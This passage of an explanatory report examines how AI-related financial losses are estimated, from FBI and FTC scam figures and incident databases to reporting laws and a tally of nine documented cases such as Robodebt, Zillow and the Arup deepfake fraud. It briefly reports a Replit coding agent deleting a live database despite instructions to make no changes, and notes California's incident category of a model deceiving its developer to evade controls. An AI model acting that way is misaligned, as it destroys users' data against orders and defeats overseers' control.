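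Advocates have used that percentage to scale up the AI figure. The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) divides the FBI's $893 million in reported losses by 14%, or multiplies it by 7.1, to get $6.3 billion. The group calls this conservative because other studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25. It is also suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, over scam advertisements, so it has an interest in showing that the losses are large.

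Multiplying reported losses by 7.1 gives too high a total if people with large losses are more likely to report them, because 14% is the share of victims who report, not the share of money lost. For example, if nine victims lose $500 each and tell nobody, while a tenth loses $100,000 and files a complaint, the reporting rate is 10%. The same method would multiply the reported $100,000 by ten and estimate losses of $1 million, when the ten victims actually lost $104,500.

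The total could also be too low, because the survey asked about reports to the police, and a victim who tells local police may never file with IC3. The survey is nine years old and covers only personal fraud, while the FBI's AI figure includes business losses. Multiplying also magnifies any errors in the label, so a complaint about a fake trading bot is counted 7.1 times too.

The FTC's yearly report on older consumers (2025) describes some evidence on how reporting varies with the size of the loss. One study it uses, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), analysed several FTC surveys and found that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles complaints about companies. Most losses in the surveys were small. In a 2017 survey of this kind, half of the victims who gave an amount had lost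 $100 or less.

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Raval measured complaint rates more directly, by checking which customers of nine fraudulent businesses appeared in the FTC's complaint database. The FTC had sued the businesses and held records of their customers. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. This method doesn't depend on people remembering whether they complained, but none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

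The FTC used Raval's rates to estimate the cost of all fraud against American consumers in 2024. Its database held $154 million in losses below $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones:

$154 million ÷ 0.020 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

Nearly all of the result comes from the second term, which applies the 6.7% rate to losses far larger than those Raval studied. The FTC therefore made a second calculation, which assumed that every victim who lost $10,000 or more had complained. This surely overstates how many of them complained, and it lowers the estimate to $31.3 billion. The true losses could lie anywhere between the FTC's two estimates, which are roughly 2.4 and 15 times the reported losses.

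Applying the same range to the FBI's AI figure would give between $2.2 billion and $13.7 billion. This is only an illustration, because the FTC's database and IC3 receive different complaints, but it shows how weak the evidence for the $6.3 billion estimate is. With an average loss of $40,000, most of the money in the AI complaints probably comes from losses above $10,000, and nobody has measured how often victims report losses of that size. If nearly all of them do, the correction for unreported AI fraud would be smaller than the low end of the FTC's range.

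### Other official statistics

The other main American source is the FTC's database, the Consumer Sentinel Network. It received 3 million fraud reports from consumers in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, about half of that amount from investment scams. In its March 2026 statement, the FTC broke these reports down by type of scam, payment method and how the scammer made contact, but gave no figure for AI. The database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including IC3, so adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice.

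The United States has no single official estimate of losses to scams, whether or not they involve AI. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FBI, the FTC and a third agency produce one together that accounts for victims who do not report. The FBI declined. Bagdoyan told Congress that the bureau considered this a poor use of police resources and thought agencies with a statistical role were better placed to do it. The FBI also disagreed with a recommendation to adopt a common definition of a scam, without which the agencies cannot easily combine their figures.

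British figures depend less on victims reporting fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of people about fraud whether or not they reported it, and has found that fewer than one in seven frauds are reported to the authorities, similar to the American figure of 14%. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, collects loss figures from its members. It reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024, and it breaks that total down by whether the customer authorised the payment and what story the criminal told.

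Singapore's police reported scam losses of S$1.1 billion for 2024, sorted by type of scam and by how the scammer reached the victim. If a bank customer in either country sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the loss would be counted under impersonation, with no separate amount for AI. Unlike the FBI's method, this sorting does not rely on victims to recognise AI, but it also produces no AI figure to compare with the $893 million.

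## Incident databases and reporting duties

People rarely go to the police when an AI system simply fails. If a city's software wrongly stops benefit payments to 400 families, for example, nobody has committed fraud, so the event will not appear in crime statistics, though it may appear in an incident database. The main databases start from news coverage and usually give financial harm a severity rating instead of recording the sum lost.

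### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit an article about a possible AI incident to the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the event to qualify. They group articles about the same event under one incident, so that it counts only once. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Nearly every entry has a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The fields that classify the harm are optional and are empty in most entries.

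The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of human editors to find incidents in news in many languages, so it finds far more than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025.

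Much of this gap comes from differences in method. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. It does not collect incidents itself. The latest count, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, was 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described how the tool worked when he built it. The model first read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only that list,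 because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents.

Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-point scale. The MIT group has since used spot-checks to improve the tool but has not yet completed a systematic validation.

### How the databases treat money

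The tracker's scale has 13 categories of harm, one of them financial, and five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Mylius describes the criteria as quantifiable, but his article does not list the dollar amounts that separate the levels of financial harm.

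Most incidents get the lowest financial rating. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data as of June 10, 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents and ten categories of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5.

The tracker also rates indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the reports. Giudici and colleagues measured how far the ratings in each category lean towards severe. Financial harm ranked fourth of ten categories for direct harm but first for inferred harm. This suggests that news reports often imply a financial loss without describing it.

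Incident 3, one of the oldest entries, dates from 2018 and lists aircraft passengers and crew as the harmed parties. The tracker rates it 4 for direct physical harm, 1 for direct harm from malicious content and 1 for inferred harm to privacy. The full record has 30 such ratings, three for each of ten categories. Giudici and colleagues do not print the three financial ratings, but the tracker can record any financial losses to the airline, its insurers and the families only as scores from 0 to 5.

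These numbers only rank incidents, so adding them up would be meaningless. Suppose level 5 began at $1 billion, a threshold invented for illustration. The ten incidents at that level could then have cost $10 billion in total, or $200 billion. If losses from AI are heavy-tailed, those ten incidents may account for most of the losses in the database, but they all have the same rating.

The AI Incident Database has a field for an actual sum, called "Total financial cost", where annotators enter an incident's stated or estimated cost "if reported". The field belongs to an older version of the Georgetown classification scheme, which AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* sets out. Annotators applied this version to only about 100 incidents, 12 of which involved financial harm. The page shows how often they chose each value in most other fields, but it only defines the cost field, so it is unclear how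 many entries contain a sum. Even if all 100 did, they would cover about 6% of the incidents now in the MIT tracker.

The OECD monitor's search filters include the industry, the type of harm and the group harmed, but not the amount lost. Oxford Economics criticises such collections for providing minimal or inconsistent information on financial cost and for focusing more on social harm than on harm to businesses.

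### Why a rising count is not a rising loss

The AI Index uses the AI Incident Database for its yearly count of incidents, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the 2023 count as 149. These figures count incidents, so they don't show whether losses from AI are growing at a similar rate.

Mengesha and colleagues explain why that does not follow. A count of incidents mixes three things:

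Recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded

If AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and the databases caught the same share of events, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean that harmful events per use fell by 22%. If the databases caught a larger share because journalists became more interested in AI failures, the fall would be larger. Total losses could have gone up or down, because they also depend on how much each event cost.

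A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, included in the same Stanford HAI report, found no rise in the share of organisations reporting an AI incident, which was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organisations that had incidents, however, half reported between three and five in 2025, up from 30% the year before. Incidents may therefore have really increased, but among a fairly constant share of organisations. The 8% is far below EY's 99%, but the two surveys asked different questions.

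The yearly counts also change after publication because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years. The MIT tracker also added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation to its original ten categories, so comparing total harms before and after the change would be misleading.

The mix of incidents has also changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to weak or unreliable systems fell. This may reflect a real rise in AI fraud, but the press may also be more likely to report a faked celebrity video than a faulty stock-control system, even if the faulty system cost more.

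Incidents also vary widely in size. In one AI Index example, fraudsters used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him, and some of the fans sent money. The account does not give the number of victims or their total losses. Mengesha and colleagues found the same problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But their estimate of the number of conversations behind those incidents rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because three of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users. Three others described safety tests.

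Some incidents involve little or no loss. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues deliberately went by the potential harm and classified the incident as if the worst case had happened. That is reasonable for a study of risks, but it would inflate a count of losses.

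Other losses are never recorded as incidents. Companies have little reason to publicise internal failures, and the databases are weakest on harm that builds up slowly. Li and colleagues point out that the two databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harm without one precipitating event is unlikely to appear. For example, a pricing model could overcharge each customer by $3 a month for five years without any single event for a newspaper to report. Coverage in the AI Incident Database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

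Williams and Scurrell call the yearly counts severe underestimates and blame commercial disincentives and the high thresholds in reporting laws. The commercial explanation is convincing, but the legal one is weaker because the AI Incident Database takes its incidents mainly from the press, not from reports to regulators. A count can also be far too low every year and still exaggerate the growth in harm if the share of events that reach the press is rising.

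### What companies tell investors

Listed companies could provide better data than newspapers if they told investors about their AI failures. American companies must describe material risks in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study from Maastricht University, analysed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to a summary by Oxford Economics. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that by 2024 companies in every industry in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had disclosed something about AI.

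Companies describe risks much more readily than they admit to incidents. In research for Oxford Economics and HCLTech, Cone and Alfi searched company filings and found no explicit reference to an AI incident. Financial companies wrote instead about their AI products, risks from suppliers, changing laws, operational errors and cybersecurity.

American banks may still have had AI incidents. Companies have to disclose an incident only if they judge it material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. A loss of $4.4 million, the average in EY's survey, would be trivial for a large bank. A bank might also describe a faulty model as an operational error, or a deepfake fraud as a cyberattack, so a search for AI incidents could miss it. The result shows that filings are a poor source of loss figures, but it is little help in estimating the size of the losses.

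Cone and Alfi propose that financial companies record AI incidents in a standard way. Their framework sorts them into five types: operational breakdowns, mistakes by tools that help staff make decisions, abnormal trading, fraud or other misuse, and breaches of privacy or compliance rules. A company would also record the direct and indirect financial impact, the kind of AI, the part of the business that used it, and the cause, such as bad data.

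The bank whose chatbot quoted the wrong mortgage rates for a week would enter the compensation it paid as a direct cost and the customers it lost as an indirect cost. It would also record that the system was a language model used in retail banking. Choosing the type of incident is harder, and two banks might choose differently, because this could be an operational failure or, if the quotes broke consumer rules, a compliance failure. The separate cost fields seem the more useful part of the proposal, since researchers could add up the costs whichever type a bank chose.

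Companies have no obligation to use the framework. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, suggest a stronger approach modelled on the SEC's rule for cyberattacks, which requires companies to report material events within four days. They want the SEC to define material AI incidents, with examples such as major outages and errors that force a company to provide compensation or other remedies to many customers. That would probably produce more reports of large failures, but the many losses too small to be material would still go unreported.

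### Laws that require incident reports

Legislators in Europe and the United States have started to require reports of serious AI incidents. The table compares the main laws with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures of all kinds at financial companies.

| Law | Who must report | Financial threshold | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | None | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
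| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | None | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | More than $1 billion in property damage, for one type of incident | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | $1 billion | From 2027 |
| DORA | Financial companies | €100,000, as one of several tests | Since January 2025 |

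The EU AI Act could eventually yield the most data, because the systems it classes as high-risk include software for hiring and for judging whether people qualify for loans. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Large numbers of reports are therefore unlikely before 2028.

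The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A purely financial loss does not clearly fit any of these. A lender whose model overcharged borrowers because of their ethnicity might have to report a breach of their rights, but if the model overcharged borrowers at random, the lender might not have to report anything, even if the borrowers lost just as much money.

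The American thresholds are so high that almost no known loss would reach them. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is catastrophic harm, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Losses from all the complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 total $893 million, so they would have fallen short even as a single incident. The other kinds do not depend on a sum of money, and Gomez and colleagues find that only one applies without confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

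SB 53 also refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding related incidents together. Suppose a flaw in one widely used model cost 50,000 small businesses $30,000 each. The total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 50,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. DORA, by contrast, requires financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

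DORA's €100,000 threshold is also thousands of times lower than the American ones, and a bank must estimate what a failure cost to apply it. By contrast, neither the state laws nor Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports to include a loss figure. A regulator could still ask for one while investigating, but researchers might never see it. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the state laws do not require public disclosure.

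Adding a cost field to the forms would not fully solve the problem, because developers often do not know what their systems cost other people. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see a model do something dangerous but not see the harm that follows outside its own systems. For instance, the developer of a voice generator might notice that a customer had cloned a finance director's voice, but only the defrauded company and its bank would know that $200,000 was missing. Somebody would have to match the developer's report with the victim's to get a usable figure.

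For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Banks track their fraud losses against a normal level and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers could do the same with harmful interactions, reporting an unusual rise instead of waiting for one large event. The banks' method works only because they first agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently. AI developers have not done this yet, and Gomez and colleagues think the small number of recorded AI incidents makes it hard to establish a normal level.

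## Losses documented case by case

Court judgments, company accounts and official inquiries often give the sum involved, which incident databases leave out, and name whoever paid it. Few losses appear in these records, so a tally built from them covers few cases, but readers can trace each entry to a public record.

The tally below includes losses that resulted from an automated system's output or a criminal's use of AI, if a court, regulator, government, police force or the company that lost the money has put a figure on them. The amounts include compensation, legal costs and fines. Money that an agency wrongly took and later returned counts once. The tally sets no threshold for how sophisticated the system had to be, because that choice changes the total more than almost any other and is easier to judge after seeing the amounts. The list is incomplete and covers nine well-known cases from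 2012 onwards.

### A deepfake video call in Hong Kong

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and followed instructions to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totalled HK$200 million. Police received a report on January 29, according to a Hong Kong Free Press (2024) article published when the victim was still an unnamed multinational. Fortune (2024) later named Arup and gave the loss as $25.6 million. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes the firm's confirmation that "fake voices and images were used".

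The Arup loss is about as close to purely AI-caused as the documented cases get. The employee was suspicious at first, but the video call seems to have overcome those suspicions. If so, a forged message alone would probably have failed, and the fraction of the loss attributable to AI is high. That fraction is unlikely to be one, since a patient criminal might have found another way in. Arup bore the loss and said its financial stability was not affected.

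### Companies that lost money through their own systems

Zillow, an American property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought and resold homes. On November 2, 2021, the company announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, lists write-downs of $407.9 million for the whole year.

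The $407.9 million is a better measure of what Zillow lost by paying the wrong prices than the $881.5 million pre-tax loss that the same filing gives for the division that ran the service in 2021. The larger figure includes interest, staff, the cost of looking after unsold homes and the cost of closing down, and the division had also lost $320 million the year before.

Zillow is often cited as an example of large losses caused by an algorithm, but its chief executive, Rich Barton, more broadly blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Zillow's published valuation model had a median error of 7.26% for homes that were not on the market, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 home. Zillow's offers may have been more or less accurate than that, but errors of this size cost a buyer money even if they are too low as often as too high. Suppose a model values two identical $400,000 homes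 at $430,000 and $370,000, and the company offers those prices. The first owner accepts and the second refuses, so the company overpays by $30,000 and gets no bargain to offset it.

A company can lose a lot of money on a model that performs roughly as its designers expected, if managers rely on it to buy enough homes. Zillow sold 15,436 homes in 2021, nearly three times as many as in 2020. Both the model and the people who chose that pace contributed to the loss, but the accounts don't show how to divide it between them.

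Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left an unused function in the program that sent its orders to the market, and that a 2005 code change had made the function defective. New code, installed incorrectly in late July 2012, triggered the function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading on August 1, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Before the market opened, another internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, which brings the total to more than $472 million. The faulty program didn't learn from data or make predictions, so this counts as an AI loss only if AI is defined to include any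 automated decision.

The smallest entry, and one of the most famous, is the C$812.02 that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

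The wrong answer clearly caused the loss, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. It is less clear whether AI caused it, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot could have been using prewritten replies. The case matters to lawyers because Air Canada had to pay, but the amount adds almost nothing to a total of losses.

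In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims a much larger sum, more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. Most of that was punitive damages, which a jury sets to punish a company, so the award is a poor measure of the harm. It still meets the rule because a court put a figure on what Tesla owed. Appeals courts can reduce such awards.

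The tally includes no cases involving AI agents. In perhaps the best-known agent failure of 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data, and no loss figure became public. Companies that repair such damage themselves seldom publish what it cost, so the tally is least complete for agent failures, the newest kind.

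### Public systems that accused the wrong people

The largest sums come from governments that used automated systems to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how the government spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported every fortnight.

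Suppose someone spent half a year unemployed and earned A$13,000 in the other half. That averages A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, even though the person had reported everything correctly. Anyone who failed to explain the difference then owed a debt.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded or cancelled debts, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a Services Australia page for claimants. In 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. The two settlements and the money collected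 total about A$1.41 billion.

SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts the total at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the two settlements plus the whole A$1.763 billion, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never received. Those demands did real harm, but people kept the money. Even A$1.41 billion may slightly overstate the money wrongly taken, because some people owed at least as much as they had paid once officials recalculated their debts properly.

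Very little of the loss comes from anything a computer scientist would call AI. Averaging income is ordinary arithmetic, and using it was a policy choice that the government kept to despite legal advice that it was unlawful and repeated defeats at a tribunal. Automation allowed officials to make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and they could hardly have pursued so many people without it.

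The Dutch childcare benefits scandal cost far more. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or serious rule-breakers and demanded their benefits back. In answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the responsible junior minister put the cost of compensating and helping them at about €6.9 billion up to the end of 2025. The budget for the whole operation was €11.3 billion, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* describes it as heading towards €12 billion.

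The tally uses the €6.9 billion already spent, which is not a measure of what the parents lost. About €1.7 billion of it was compensation under the main scheme. The operation also clears parents' debts, pays further damages and employs staff to process the cases. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that after a full assessment. When members of parliament asked how often the payments exceeded the actual damage, the answer listed the payments without estimating the damage. Some parents clearly lost more, since about 19,000 had applied for additional compensation by March 2026. Delays also add to the cost, because the agency can owe penalty payments when it misses a court-ordered deadline for deciding a case. It missed 14,083 of 17,937 such deadlines.

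The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff would check. In 2021 the country's data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, partly for using nationality as a sign of risk in that system. However, people carried out the checks, and under a harsh reading of the law, small errors led to demands for full repayment. If the model had picked parents at random, the same policy would have ruined a different set of families. The model's bias probably had more effect on who suffered than on how much the state eventually had to pay.

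From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that it had imposed large fines automatically and that no human had double-checked the results. MiDAS produced fraud findings against 49,910 people in 62,784 cases. A review reversed 85% of the accusations and the agency began refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), an article in a union newspaper.

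The state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described the payment as compensation for wrongful collection after an "auto-adjudication process". The entry is $40.8 million because the state paid both the refunds and the settlement, though some people may have received money from both. The review suggests that a human check would have stopped most of the accusations, which makes automation a large part of the cause. However, MiDAS seems to have worked by fixed rules, as Robodebt did.

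Private lenders and employers have paid much less for biased systems. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The alleged harm came from the models' output, but the two sides negotiated the sum, and it does not measure how much the rejected applicants lost.

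### What the cases add up to

The table converts foreign sums at round rates of $1.15 to the euro, $0.65 to the Australian dollar and $0.74 to the Canadian dollar.

| Case | Sum | In US dollars | Who bore it | Record | AI's part in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | €6.9 billion, spent by end of 2025 | $7.94 billion | Parents, then the state | Minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer | Model chose whom to check; staff and strict rules did the rest |
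| Robodebt | A$1.41 billion | $917 million | Benefit claimants, then the state | Judgment of the Federal Court of Australia | Simple averaging |
| Knight Capital | $472 million | $472 million | The company | Findings of the SEC | None in a strict sense; faulty code |
| Zillow | $407.9 million | $408 million | The company | Annual report of Zillow Group | Partial; shared with management |
| Tesla | More than $240 million | $240 million | The company, if it pays in full | Jury award, from EconoFact | Partial; the jury divided the blame |
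| MiDAS | $40.8 million | $41 million | Benefit claimants, then the state | Agency statements and court settlement | Large, but probably fixed rules |
| Arup | HK$200 million | $26 million | The company | Police and company statements | Large |
| Earnest | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | The company; applicants' losses unknown | State settlement | Large, if the allegations are right |
| Air Canada | C$812.02 | $600 | The company | Ruling of the Civil Resolution Tribunal | Unclear; type of chatbot unknown |

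The total is about $10.0 billion. The Dutch case makes up 79% of it, and the Dutch case and Robodebt together make up 88%. A hundred more frauds the size of the one against Arup would add about $2.6 billion, about a third of the Dutch entry. Using the Dutch budget of €11.3 billion instead of the money spent so far would raise the total to $15.1 billion, of which the Dutch case and Robodebt would make up 92%.

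Counting only the €1.7 billion in main compensation in the Dutch case would lower the total just as sharply, to about $4.1 billion. The losses span more than a decade, so none of these totals is an annual figure.

### What counts as AI

Knight Capital and Robodebt together contribute almost $1.4 billion, although both cases involved systems that followed simple rules. The argument for including them is that the systems' simplicity did not reduce the harm to victims. In Robodebt, an agency issued hundreds of thousands of demands for money because of one bad assumption, and an agency using a more advanced model could do the same.

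The opposing argument is that what to include depends on the purpose of the total. A study of automation in government should include Robodebt, but an estimate of the harm from systems that learn from data should leave it out, because research on those systems would not have corrected an unlawful averaging rule or a badly installed program. The preamble to the EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

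Removing Knight Capital, Robodebt and MiDAS leaves about $8.6 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the Dutch case, which involved a learning model, though the model probably did not determine most of the cost. Without the Dutch case, $676 million remains, 96% of it from Zillow and Tesla. Both companies' losses also had other causes. If AI caused half of each company's loss, a guess made only for illustration, the total would be about $350 million.

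The same nine cases can therefore support a total of $10 billion or $350 million. The smaller total is closer to the loss AI caused, but it depends on judgments not found in any of the documents. Most of the larger total is not AI-caused loss, although it is better documented.

### Share prices and copyright payments

On February 8, 2023, the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion after people noticed a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in promotional material for its chatbot Bard. Including that fall would make the tally 11 times as large.

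Alphabet's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it can fall by $100 billion in a day even if the company pays nothing and most shareholders do not sell. Investors were also reacting to competition, because Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before. A total that counts falls after bad AI news as losses should also subtract the rises after good AI news, which would probably turn it into a large gain.

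Adding a fall in a company's share value to the losses in its accounts can also count some of the same money twice, because investors mark shares down partly when they expect such losses. At the end of June 2021, outside investors held Zillow shares worth $27.4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would have come to $2.7 billion, nearly seven times the year's write-downs.

Copyright payments are harder to dismiss because money changes hands. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim over books. EconoFact describes it as the largest copyright settlement in history and lists it among the major legal claims resulting from AI systems. An insurer deciding whether to cover an AI company would want to know about it.

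The settlement still does not belong in this tally. The dispute was about pirated books that Anthropic had collected, and the authors would have had the same complaint even if Claude had never given a wrong answer. It involved no misuse of an AI system, no deployment failure and no bias. For Anthropic, the settlement is closer to paying late for materials. Adding it would raise the broad total by only 15%, but would more than triple the strict total of $676 million. Similar cases against OpenAI and Meta were also under way in May 2026, so copyright cases could soon make up most of any tally that included them.

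### Why so little bias appears in the records

The Earnest settlement makes up about 0.02% of the tally. Biased lending and hiring probably account for a far larger share of actual losses, because people who are denied a loan or a job seldom find out that a biased system was the reason.

A person who receives a demand for A$4,000 knows that something has happened and can dispute it, but a rejected job applicant gets the same short email whether or not the software was fair. American lenders have to give the main reasons for refusing a loan, but an applicant can't learn from "insufficient credit history" that the lender accepted people with similar records from another group. Finding that out requires comparing many applications, which usually only the lender or employer has.

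A US case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, came to light after a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants lost out as a result. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023, or less than $2,000 per applicant. A model that gave older applicants slightly lower scores would be much harder to catch than a fixed age cutoff, because changing the date of birth on one application might not change the result.

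Even people who know that a system has harmed them often receive nothing through the courts. In Michigan, MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected. A state supreme court ruling then limited the case to people who first had money seized on or after March 9, 2015, which left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives a similar figure of about 3,000 for the people the settlement covers. All of them had wages or a tax refund seized, a loss they were likely to notice.

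Victims also differ in how much attention they get. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a formal public response, such as an acknowledgement from the company responsible. Among those 48, they found tentative evidence that organisations tend to receive fuller responses than individual users, for example a formal investigation instead of a blog post. The evidence is weak because there were so few responses, and it covers all kinds of harm. But bias mostly affects individuals, so if the pattern is real, it would make records of bias losses even scarcer.

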